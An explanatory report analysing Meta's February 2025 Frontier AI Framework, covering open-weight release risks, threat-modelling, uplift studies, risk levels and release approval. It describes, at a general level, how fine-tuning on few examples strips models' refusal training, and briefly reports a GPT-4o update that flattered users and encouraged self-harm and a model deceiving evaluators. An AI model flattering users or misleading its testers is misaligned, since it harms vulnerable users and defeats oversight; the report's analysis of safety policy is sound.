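# Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 and its role in open-weight release decisions

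## Why Meta published the framework in February 2025

On 3 February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework. The document sets out how Meta tests its most advanced AI models for the ability to help cause mass harm through cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and at what level of risk it would withhold a model or stop developing it. METR, the research nonprofit that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In March 2025 the comparison listed twelve such policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

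Those three companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. Meta gave its Llama language models away, so it had to decide which models it could permanently release to the public.

### What a company gives up when it releases weights

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are freely available for download. Meta usually calls this "open source", a label that Fortune (2025) noted many people dispute. They dispute it because open-source software in the strict sense may be used for any purpose, whereas Meta's own licence for Llama 2 lists forbidden uses.

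When a company runs a model as a service, every request passes through computers it controls. It can screen requests and answers, check who its customers are, close accounts and replace the model overnight. A downloaded model runs on the user's hardware, where the developer can't see how it is used. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how little of the usual protection remains once the weights are released. A developer can ship filters with the weights, but the user can switch them off. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests puts the safeguard in the weights themselves, but users can undo this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it briefly on examples they choose until it stops refusing. Thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled this way already exist. Researchers have tried to harden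 open models against such tampering, but according to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the hardening.

A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran as a service. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. It could have stopped distributing the model, but existing copies would have kept working.

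*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that this problem is not unique to open weights, because many companies that keep their weights private sell fine-tuning as a service, and the same attack works there. It recounts how researchers broke the safety training of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own interface, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20, and did the same to Llama 2. This shows how fragile safety training is, but OpenAI still has more control over its model. It can inspect the data that customers submit for fine-tuning and withdraw the service, while Meta can do neither once someone has downloaded Llama. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that because most safeguards applied at deployment disappear once the weights are released, open-weight models need a different margin of safety, presumably a wider one.

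The loss of control also makes open weights useful, because outsiders can take the model apart, adapt it and study it without asking permission. Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, whose open weights let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the state of the art.

### Meta's position before 2025

Meta had conceded well before the framework that openness has limits. In its statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, dated 20 October 2023, Meta (2023) wrote that "Not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences", but it gave no test for deciding which ones are. The statement's "Responsible Capability Scaling" section covers past safety work and the voluntary commitments Meta had made to the White House that July, but names no level of risk at which Meta would hold a model back. Meta also reported that it had tested Llama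 2 for help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and described the findings as "marginal".

Under the statement's heading on monitoring for misuse after deployment, Meta wrote only "See response above", which refers to a list of places where people can report bugs, risky outputs and breaches of the Llama licence. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do little to monitor misuse beyond relying on such reports.

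Public advocacy for openness increased in 2024. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a blog post that year that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". Fortune later summarised the post as saying that he wanted more people to share in the benefits of AI and did not want a few companies to hold the power. Meta therefore had a firm public stance in favour of releasing weights, with an exception that nobody outside the company could apply.

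### What the Seoul commitments required

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, Meta and fifteen other companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments required several things that Meta's 2023 statement lacked.

Each company was to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it arrived at them, and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose such a risk. According to a footnote, "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Each company was also to describe how it would keep risks below its thresholds, and to develop and deploy models further only if it judged that the risk remaining after safeguards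 would stay below them. If no safeguards could achieve that, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". By the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025, they were to publish a safety framework showing how they had done all this.

The companies had a great deal of freedom within those terms. They chose their own thresholds, and could base them on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. They were to take input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They could also change their approach, provided they published the change and their reasons. The commitments contain no penalty for a company that ignores them.

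They also provide little guidance on open weights. The text mentions weights twice, both times in provisions on securing weights that a company has not released. It does not distinguish publishing weights from launching a chatbot, so "deploy" has to cover both. A signatory that released weights therefore had to work out for itself what it means to keep risk below a threshold after losing control of the model.

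### The announcement of 3 February

Meta published the framework about a week before the Paris summit. In the accompanying post, *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, Meta says the framework sets out how it considers risk "in our model-release decisions", in line with the promise it made in Seoul. Meta says it aims to get the most benefit for society from its advanced models, including innovation and competition, while guarding against the most serious risks. It adds that concentrating on cyber, chemical and biological threats helps protect national security, and that it hopes publishing the framework will advance research on how to evaluate AI.

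The post's phrase about release decisions is narrower than the Seoul wording, which covers developing a model as well as deploying it, and "consideration of risk" is weaker than a promise not to deploy. The framework goes further than the post on both counts. In it, Meta (2025) commits to stopping development of a model at the highest of its three risk levels if it cannot mitigate the risk. Still, the emphasis on release suits a company that often releases its models' weights, because no later decision by Meta can bind anyone who already holds a copy.

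Meta begins the post by arguing for open source, before describing the framework. It argues that free access to expensive technology levels the playing field, and that competition then produces better tools. Meta calls open sourcing "not optional" and says it is essential if America is to keep its lead in technology, economic growth and national security. It offers no evidence for this claim in the post, and goes on to advise the United States to favour a "balanced approach to risk assessment that encourages innovation". This reads as an argument addressed to US policymakers. It has no bearing on whether a given model is safe to release, but it is relevant to the framework, because Meta also states that the framework takes the benefits of its technology into account.

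Meta also argues that openness improves safety, because outsiders who can download a model can test it independently and Meta can learn from what they find. This is true, and research on DeepSeek's R1 supports it. However, the lessons mostly help the next model. If outsiders discover a dangerous ability in weights that Meta has already published, Meta can release a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

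Meta wrote in the framework that it intended to "continue to openly release models to the ecosystem", in line with the processes the document described.

### Deadline, criticism or DeepSeek

Some press coverage suggested motives beyond the Seoul commitments. Techzine's *Meta will not disclose high-risk and highly critical AI models*, which credits TechCrunch, presents the framework as a response to criticism of Meta's open releases, including the complaint that a US adversary had allegedly used Llama to build a military chatbot. It adds that the framework could also be a response to DeepSeek, whose models were open and had few safeguards. Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* discusses the framework alongside DeepSeek but does not claim that one led to the other.

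DeepSeek is the weaker of these explanations. Meta was certainly paying attention to R1. On 27 January, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) relayed a report that the company had assembled four "war rooms" of engineers in response. But their job was to find out how DeepSeek had built a model that might rival Meta's own, which suggests a worry about competition. Meta had also promised to publish a framework, with a deadline, eight months before R1 came out in January 2025. The framework relies on threat modelling with outside experts and review by several departments, and it seems unlikely that a company could put that together in a few weeks. At most, DeepSeek may have influenced the tone of the announcement, which mentions a "fiercely competitive global landscape" and stresses American leadership, but this is a guess, since the post names neither DeepSeek nor China.

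Criticism of Meta's openness is a more likely reason for at least some of the framework's content. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession" after the company's long campaign for open source. The group also pointed out that Meta's decision to publish was not entirely voluntary, because the company had signed commitments in Seoul. The concession itself dated back to the 2023 statement. In February 2025, Meta added a set of thresholds and consequences for reaching them, as the Seoul commitments called for.

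So the deadline explains the date, and Meta itself cited the Seoul promise. It is less clear that the deadline explains why Meta complied, because companies could let it pass. xAI's first version, a draft, is dated 20 February, after the summit had ended. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated running list that must be later than the summit because it includes xAI's framework, shows no safety framework for four of the original sixteen signatories: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Mistral is the most relevant of these because it also releases open weights and has its headquarters in Paris. Meta could also have let the deadline pass, but it chose to publish. It may well have done so partly to answer its critics and keep governments comfortable with open releases, though no public evidence settles this.

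### Version 1.1 and the initial version

The change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the renamed second version of the framework, lists only two versions: an "Initial version" of 3 February 2025 and version 2.0 of 7 April 2026. The copy in AGORA, a public database of AI governance documents, is labelled "Version 1.1", which suggests that a different version came first. But AGORA gives that copy the same February date, and in its text Meta calls the document "the first iteration".

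The wording supports the same conclusion. Meta's log explains the 2026 changes by quoting the old text, including the phrase "uniquely enable", the instruction "Do not release" and a definition of frontier AI as models "that exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". All three quotations appear in the 1.1 copy, as does the passage on thresholds that METR quoted in March 2025. METR's running list also gives update dates for several companies' policies but none for Meta's.

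A cached copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki shows a second date, 14 July 2025, next to the original one, but does not indicate what Meta changed. The second date may reflect an edit to the web page alone. Most likely "1.1" is either Meta's own number for the initial version or that version with corrections too small to log. It is the text to use when judging the models that Meta released before April 2026.

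## How a model's risk level is assessed

### Which models count as frontier AI

The framework applies only to "frontier AI", which it defines in two different ways. The introduction includes forthcoming models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", while the appendix includes only models that "exceed" those capabilities.

The difference matters if Meta trains a model that only equals the strongest one available, and a rival sells access to that one. The introduction requires Meta to assess its model before releasing the weights, but the appendix places the model outside the framework, although Meta's wider governance programme would still apply. Releasing the weights would change a good deal, because Meta would give up the control that the rival keeps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends standardised evaluation for open-weight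 models that match the best closed models, and lighter measures only for those well below that level.

The introduction is probably the better guide to the 2025 text, because Meta sets out the scope there and ties it to the Seoul commitments, whereas the appendix offers its definitions only "to aid understanding". However, the change log for Meta's April 2026 revision quoted the "exceed" wording as the old definition.

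Neither version specifies whether a model must lead overall or only in a dangerous field. A model could be mediocre at most tasks and still be the best in the world at finding software flaws. The 2026 definition settles this by counting any model that is reasonably likely to be more capable in one of the risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones. It also counts any model that is likely to equal one Meta has already judged dangerous without safeguards, or whose training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

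### Starting from the harm

For a model in scope, Meta starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes, which are large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harms. It works out how someone could cause each one, then writes threat scenarios that describe how an actor could use a model for an essential part of that path. From each scenario, Meta derives the enabling capabilities, which are the abilities a model would need to make the scenario possible. Meta calls this process threat modelling and does it in workshops that include outside experts where it considers them relevant.

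Most developers start with capabilities instead. They name something a model might be able to do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen, and require safeguards once a model can do it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, found in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that this was the most common type of threshold, and cited Meta for the outcome-based alternative.

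Meta bases its risk thresholds on outcomes rather than capabilities, mainly because the same ability can serve good and bad ends. For example, it lists summarising scientific information for non-experts as an enabling capability for chemical and biological weapons. Any chatbot can do this, so every model would meet a threshold based on that ability alone. Meta also expects its list of outcomes to last longer than a list of capabilities, which would need rewriting as the technology changed, and it wants to concentrate on a few urgent harms.

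The two approaches differ less in practice than this suggests. Meta still has to test capabilities to find out whether a scenario is possible, and METR lists Meta as one of nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds. Capability thresholds can also depend on who would misuse a model. For example, Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction concerns models that help people with basic technical backgrounds.

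Meta also judges whether a model's capabilities would lead to harm, which makes the result harder to check from outside. Anyone can test whether a model passes a virology exam, but outsiders can't repeat Meta's assessment because it does not publish the full steps of its scenarios or the full list of enabling capabilities. Meta cites security as the reason, which is reasonable for weapons.

### The criteria and the six outcomes

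An outcome enters the framework only if it meets all four of Meta's criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta can trace a causal path to the outcome and define at least one threat scenario along it that testers can simulate.
- **Catastrophic:** The harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** Existing tools and resources do not already allow the outcome as described, for example at that scale, by that kind of actor or at that cost.
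- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to stop it.

Meta lists six outcomes that meet these criteria, three in cybersecurity and three in chemical and biological weapons.

| Outcome | Example of an enabling capability |
|---|---|
| Cyber 1: automated attack, from start to finish, on a company-sized network with best-practice protection | Solving complex hacking challenges at a professional's level |
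| Cyber 2: automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular, well-protected software before defenders can fix them | Finding and exploiting flaws in large, real code bases |
| Cyber 3: widespread economic damage through long-running scams carried out at scale | Planning and completing tasks with many steps, using software tools |
| Chemical and biological 1: spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill | Graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry |
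| Chemical and biological 2: spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled people | Doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant speciality |
| Chemical and biological 3: development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities by highly skilled people | Doctoral-level proficiency and use of biological design software |

Meta may add outcomes to the list and remove any that no longer meet the criteria. The "net new" criterion could lead to removals because the 2025 text does not exclude AI from "existing tools and resources". Once another developer's model made an outcome possible, that outcome would arguably no longer be new, and Meta could remove it just as the danger became real.

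### Objections to the scope

All six outcomes involve people misusing a model. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) calls it strange that Meta ignored catastrophic risks from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when experts expected agents to be a major trend that year. Eight of the eleven other companies' policies in METR's December 2025 comparison cover loss of control, misalignment, autonomy or AI that automates AI research. G42, an Emirati company, similarly limits its policy to biological threats and cyberattacks.

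Meta says it keeps the scope narrow so that it can concentrate on the most urgent outcomes rather than spread its efforts over "theoretical risks" that its technology may not plausibly present. The plausibility criterion also supports a narrow scope, since Meta needs a scenario it can simulate, and tests for loss of control were immature in early 2025.

The argument about testing has some merit. Even when Meta added loss of control to the framework in April 2026, it described threat modelling in that area as "nascent". But a risk that is hard to simulate can still be large, and the criterion does not separate how large a risk is from how easily it can be simulated. Meta also knew in 2025 that the relevant abilities might appear. The original framework mentions that deception could make test results unreliable and that automated AI research could make a model more capable, but it treats both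 as complications for testing rather than as sources of harm.

A second complaint, made without elaboration in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, is that Meta set the cyber outcomes too high. The framework's wording supports this. The scenario for Cyber 1 requires "complete end to end automation" against a fully patched network with state-of-the-art defences. This excludes a model that let criminals break into ordinary, badly maintained networks, or one that automated most of an attack and left the rest to a person. Cyber 2 counts only flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more, on average, to find.

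The "net new" criterion partly explains the high bar. Criminals already break into badly defended companies, so Meta had to describe something they can't yet do. A model can also reach the high risk level without carrying out a whole scenario, if it gives "significant uplift" towards one. That softens the objection to the high bar, though it depends heavily on the judgment of the people who decide what is significant. Meta lowered the bar in the 2026 version of Cyber 1, which concerns targets with security "typical for that class of environment" and requires only that a model contribute substantially to the attack.

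### From the first check to deeper tests

Before building a model, Meta sets out its expected abilities, uses and computing needs, and picks a "reference class" of similar models, both its own and other developers'. Throughout development, Meta compares the new model with this class to check whether progress is as expected and to decide which tests and safeguards are needed. If Meta expects the model to go well beyond the current frontier, it runs a new threat modelling exercise in advance to look for new risks.

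Meta checks an early version of the model for the enabling capabilities to rule out danger. If the model is too weak on these capabilities to make any scenario possible, Meta continues training and monitoring it. Otherwise, Meta tests whether the model would make a scenario possible. Once the model reaches certain levels of performance in the relevant field, Meta also asks specialists to try to get dangerous help from it, which Meta calls red teaming.

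According to the framework, the first check looks for "all of these enabling capabilities". The Center for AI Policy objects that a model that helps with only one important step would therefore escape this check. The objection is fair where a person could supply what the model lacks. For example, a skilled chemist may need only a model that is excellent at planning, even if it is weak in chemistry. But the objection somewhat overstates the gap, because Meta can also order deeper tests based on the reference class, whether or not every capability is present.

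The deeper tests assess whether the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which the appendix defines to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This is the test for critical risk. They also assess uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they already have. Significant uplift separates high risk from moderate risk.

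The Center for AI Policy found the word "uniquely" unclear, and asked whether a model would still qualify if another model could do the same. Read literally, the appendix implies that it would not. This undermines Meta's argument that an essential step "is still a barrier" to catastrophe if its model does not uniquely enable it. The argument holds when the model cannot enable the step, but when two models can, neither does so uniquely and the step is no longer a barrier.

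Meta also tries to test the model as an attacker would use it, by preparing a version that accounts for the tools and scaffolding such an actor could have. Scaffolding is software built around a model that lets it, for instance, run programs and work through a long task. Meta may also consider the actor's money and access to computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory. For an open-weight release, the important enhancement to consider is hostile fine-tuning, in which an attacker continues the model's training. The 2025 text allows for enhancements in general but does not name this one, whereas the 2026 version explicitly covers it. Meta usually repeats its tests as training nears its end.

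### Who decides what counts as significant

Meta sets no numerical cut-off at either stage. According to its footnotes, current tests cannot provide fixed scores that would show "sufficient performance" on the enabling capabilities, and the science of evaluation is not robust enough for "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". Experts instead weigh the evidence, with third parties "where appropriate", and senior managers approve the final assessment of uplift. This is not unusual. METR found that most companies do not rely heavily on numerical benchmarks and named xAI and Magic as the exceptions. But the lack of a cut-off is in tension with the Seoul commitments, under which it should be possible to tell whether a company has crossed its own threshold.

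The results of uplift studies can leave a lot of room for judgment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models from mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

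It isn't obvious whether that is significant uplift. If Meta had set its threshold at a doubling of success, the models would pass on the central estimate and fail on the upper end of the range. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that a developer can compare either figure with its threshold, and they advise further testing when the range overlaps the threshold. They also recommend stricter thresholds for open-weight models, perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert. Because Meta set no numerical threshold, its managers have to decide how much uplift is too much and how certain they need to be, and they can do so after seeing the results.

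The assessment also depends on which tasks are tested. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based problems as novices with only the internet. Meta's scenarios for low-skilled actors cover both kinds of work, since one concerns scientific and operational ability and another requires people to carry out laboratory procedures consistently. Based on these two studies, a mid-2025 model could look dangerous under the first scenario and fairly harmless under the second.

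### What the control group may use

Both trials kept AI away from the control group, which Meta's framework does not require. In its appendix, Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have only "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". Giving the control group those models can change the result a great deal, as a hypothetical study illustrates.

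Suppose Meta recruits 300 novices, divides them into three groups of 100, and gives them a harmless laboratory exercise that stands in for one step of a threat scenario. All the figures in this example are made up.

| Resources | Successes out of 100 | Uplift from the new model, against this group |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and the internet | 10 | 20 percentage points, or 3 times the success rate |
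| Textbooks, the internet and existing AI models | 24 | 6 percentage points, or 1.25 times the success rate |
| All of these and the new model | 30 | n/a |

The new model is equally capable in both comparisons. People using it succeed three times as often as people using textbooks and the internet, and a reviewer would probably call that difference significant. Their success rate is six percentage points higher than that of people who already have AI. With groups of this size, the margin of error on that difference is about twelve points either way, so the model may have added nothing.

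The effect also appears in real results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a controlled trial in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave an uplift of 2.53 times and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 gave one of 1.70 times. If the control group had been free to use Sonnet 4, the measured uplift from Opus 4 would have been roughly 1.5 times.

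The argument for including existing models is that a release matters only for what it adds. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one denies everyone its benefits without stopping any attacker. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the added danger "marginal risk" and says that considering it keeps restrictions proportionate. OpenAI reasoned the same way before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI gave more weight than usual to what the model added to existing technology, because the company could do little after release. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to make it as dangerous as possible and found that it might slightly increase biological capabilities compared with other open models but did not substantially advance the frontier. That finding contributed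 to the decision to release the model.

The two comparisons can give very different results for the same model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam, an open-weight model, a score of 48.5% on a test of practical molecular biology, where 33% is above the median expert's score. However, Beam ranked eighth among the 13 models tested, and the top model, Kimi K3, scored 59.3%. Reflection AI judges risk relative to comparable open-weight models, and on that basis, after a wider set of tests, it put Beam in its "Limited" risk category for biological weapons.

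The main objection is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose Meta releases the model in the invented study, and it joins the "existing" models in the next control group. If each of the next two models also raises the success rate by a factor of 1.25, about 47 of 100 novices will succeed. That is nearly five times as many as succeeded with textbooks and the internet, yet no study will have found an uplift of more than 1.25. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and advises developers to set a tolerable level of total risk before they measure increments. Raman and colleagues accept that comparing a new model with others can be valuable, but reject it as the only test, especially for open weights, calling sole reliance on it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

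Other companies avoided this drift by comparing their models with a fixed baseline. Anthropic's policy, as METR quoted it in March 2025, measured help with weapons against "2023-level online resources". By December 2025, OpenAI was using the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind was using a baseline without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, however, even a model that adds nothing to what people can download for free will eventually fail the comparison.

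The assessment also depends on which existing models the control group may use. The case for including open-weight models of similar ability is strong, but it is much weaker for closed models whose developers can still intervene. The 2025 framework permits both, since it refers only to "existing AI models". The Effective Altruism Forum post calls the definition a loophole, although under its interpretation the wording allows a release only where an existing model is similarly dangerous "given how it's deployed". A well-guarded closed model would then not justify releasing an equally capable open one, but Meta did not write this condition into the framework.

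Since April 2026, Meta has judged whether an outcome is "net new" by what people could do "without access to general-purpose AI", so it can no longer drop an outcome from the list because a rival's model already makes it possible. Meta did not change its definition of an uplift study, in which the control group still has access to existing AI models.

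## What each risk level means for releasing the weights

After testing a model, Meta places it at one of three levels. Meta sets out the levels in a table in the framework, condensed here:

| Level | Definition | Security | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | The model would not give significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Depends on the form of release | Release, with safeguards that depend on the test results and the form of release |
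| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry one out | Only a core research team has access, with protection against hacking and theft | Do not release; add safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment context | Only a small number of experts have access, with protection as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable" | Stop development |

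Moderate is the lowest level, so it includes even harmless models. Oddly, Meta qualifies its promise of protection against theft only for critical models, the most dangerous ones, which it will protect as far as is "technically feasible" and "commercially practicable". It may not have wanted to guarantee a defence against state hackers that no company can provide, but that would explain only the first condition.

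The threshold between moderate and high risk matters most to people who want to download the weights, because Meta doesn't release models rated high or critical. A critical rating also means Meta must stop developing the model.

### Significant uplift and unique enablement

A high-risk model brings people closer to carrying out a threat scenario, while a critical-risk model lets them carry out one they could not have carried out without it. In Meta's fraud scenario, for example, software runs an entire scam, from grooming the victim to moving the money, for much less than criminals charge for such services. A model that writes persuasive messages but needs a person to handle the money might give significant uplift. A model that runs the whole scam that cheaply would uniquely enable the scenario, provided nothing else could.

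One objection is that this distinction makes no practical difference. Under the "net new" criterion, an outcome can count as new because nobody can yet achieve it at a particular cost. Attackers have already used biological weapons, as in the anthrax letters of 2001, but a model that makes any step of such an attack cheaper makes the attack possible on a budget that was previously too small. On this argument, the model has "uniquely enabled" the cheaper attack, so every model that gives uplift is critical rather than high.

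Meta judges a model against scenarios it has written in advance, and most of these specify the actor or the cost. This mostly settles whether a model that makes an attack cheaper enables a scenario or only gives uplift. The scenarios for medium-impact weapons concern small groups of low or moderate skill, so a model that halves a trained scientist's costs does not enable them. For scams, suppose a service costs $10,000 on the black market and Meta's experts take "significantly less" to mean under $3,000. A model that cuts the cost to $7,000 gives uplift, while one that cuts it to $2,000 enables the scenario.

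The objection holds where a scenario is defined by degree. In the scenario for new biological weapons, a group with extensive resources can "meaningfully accelerate" the development of an agent. It is hard to see how a model could give such a group significant uplift without also meaningfully accelerating its work, so a high rating would almost never apply.

The Center for AI Policy raised the related question of whether a model "uniquely" enables a weapon that a small group of human experts could also design. The answer depends on who the scenario involves. If it involves unskilled people, what experts can do matters only if they are willing to help. If it involves experts who can already do everything it describes, the model has not uniquely enabled anything.

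The definitions also do not cover a model that enables a threat scenario which a rival's model also enables. Such a model is not critical, but it does not fit the definition of high either, because a high-risk model "does not enable execution of any threat scenario". If the control group in Meta's uplift study has the rival's model, Meta may rate its own model moderate and could then publish the weights, even though the model lets someone carry out an entire threat scenario.

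### Who approves a release

Before a release, Meta assesses the residual risk, or the risk that remains after safeguards, based on the risk assessment, the results of tests throughout training and the safeguards in place. The relevant research or product teams review this assessment, along with reviewers from several disciplines "as needed". A leadership team then asks for more tests or information, requires more safeguards or other improvements, or approves the release. Meta does not list outright refusal as an option, but the team can hold a model back indefinitely by asking for more work.

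*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored 75% for its process for deciding whether a model goes ahead, the same as five other companies, but only 15% for governance as a whole, below the median of 20%. It scored zero for internal audit, and the paper found no explicit role for anyone to challenge management's decisions. The scores cover only what companies had written down, so Meta may have unpublished checks. But Meta's framework does not name the members of the leadership team, and it gives nobody outside the company the power to block a release.

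The framework also allows Meta to weigh a model's benefits, but only below the critical level. Meta has committed to stop developing a critical-risk model if it cannot mitigate the risk, however useful the model might be. For a moderate-risk model, Meta can weigh benefits freely when deciding how to release it.

The rules for high-risk models are harder to reconcile. Meta considers the benefits of such a model because it is below the critical level, yet also states flatly that it "will not release the frontier AI externally". The most natural reading is that benefits can influence what Meta does with the model, such as which safeguards it tries, but cannot justify releasing it while it remains high-risk. This fits Meta's explanation that considering benefits leads it to look for safeguards that deal with significant risks without eliminating the benefits.

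Meta gives no method for weighing benefits against risks and accepts that doing so will always be partly subjective. The benefits could also affect the risk rating, because the senior managers who decide whether uplift is "significant" presumably know what a release would be worth to the company.

### The same model in a product and as a download

Meta assesses a model for a particular form of release, so the same weights can receive two different ratings. For example, a model provides significant uplift if, without safeguards, it makes novices much better at the laboratory work in one of Meta's biological scenarios, even though they still cannot complete it.

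Meta first considers using the model for an assistant in WhatsApp. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, adds a filter that screens questions and answers, and closes the accounts of people who keep making such requests. Testers attack the system with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards, and obtain almost nothing useful. Meta rates the residual risk as moderate, and the leadership team approves the launch.

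Six months later, Meta considers publishing the weights. Testers now have to act as an attacker with a private copy would. They leave out the filter and train the model until it stops refusing. Novices using this version do as well as they did before Meta added safeguards, so the model is high-risk for this form of release and Meta is not allowed to publish the weights.

The framework supports this result. Meta says it tests whether risks will stay within its thresholds under the "target release approach", and its definition of critical risk refers to the "proposed deployment context". The danger depends partly on how a model is released, because people can do more with a copy of their own.

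The framework is less clear about whether a rating describes the model before or after safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), companies typically apply two thresholds in sequence. The first identifies abilities that could be dangerous without additional safeguards, and the second determines whether a model with those abilities is safe to deploy or train further with the safeguards in place. Meta uses one scale for both. Its instruction to reduce a high-risk model's risk "to moderate levels" implies that effective safeguards can change the rating, as in the example. In the 2026 version, Meta assigns the level before safeguards are applied.

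The framework lists four examples of safeguards, and they fare very differently once someone has downloaded the weights:

| Safeguard | In Meta's own products | After a download |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The model refuses dangerous requests unless a user finds a jailbreak | The user can train the refusals away |
| Misuse filtering and response protocols | Meta can screen requests and act against offenders | The user can remove the filter, and Meta does not see the requests |
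| Sanctions screening and geographic limits | Meta can check users whenever they connect | Meta can check whoever downloads from it, but not people who receive copies from others |
| Staged release | Meta can widen access gradually and reverse a step | Meta cannot reverse the last step, but defences built during earlier stages remain |

METR reported that Magic, a company that builds coding models, put particular emphasis on preventing theft of its weights because safeguards like these depend on keeping the weights private. In an open release, Meta would make its weights public.

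Staged release is the partial exception, because Meta could give software makers early access to a model that finds security flaws, and they could fix many of those flaws before it published the weights. The model would be just as capable, but an attacker would have fewer flaws to exploit. This is less promising for biological weapons, because society cannot build defenses against a new pathogen in a few weeks.

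Another option is to remove dangerous material from the training data. METR's comparison shows that Amazon reviewed its data for this purpose and that OpenAI named redaction as a possible safeguard. Meta's list, which contains only examples, does not include this option. Removing the material would suit an open release better than refusals do, because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing knowledge instead of just disabling its refusals.

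Meta's plans for testing safeguards are also weakest for open releases. Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta commits to stress-testing safeguards only for models it is not considering for external release. They also gave Meta 10% for specifying how well its safeguards must work, because it left "moderate levels" undefined. This score is a little harsh, since Meta's table defines moderate risk as the absence of significant uplift, though that leaves "significant" undefined.

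### What counts as a release

Meta's table gives the rule for high-risk models as "Do not release". In the appendix, Meta defines "release" to include three forms of access:

- **Closed deployment:** Meta uses the model internally or in its products, without making it directly available to external partners.
- **Limited release:** Meta gives the model to a small set of trusted external partners.
- **Full release:** Meta releases the model externally for open research and development.

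If this definition applies to the table, Meta cannot put a high-risk model into WhatsApp, or even deploy it to its own staff, until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. The security measure for high-risk models fits this strict reading, since it limits access to a core research team.

But where Meta explains the rule in the body of the framework, it promises only not to release such a model "externally". The appendix uses that word for limited and full release but not for closed deployment. On this looser reading, Meta could put a high-risk model into public products as long as it did not give the model to anyone outside the company. The framework also describes how Meta will test the safeguards of models that it does not plan to release externally, taking their "narrower availability" into account. Such tests would make little sense if these models could never leave the research team.

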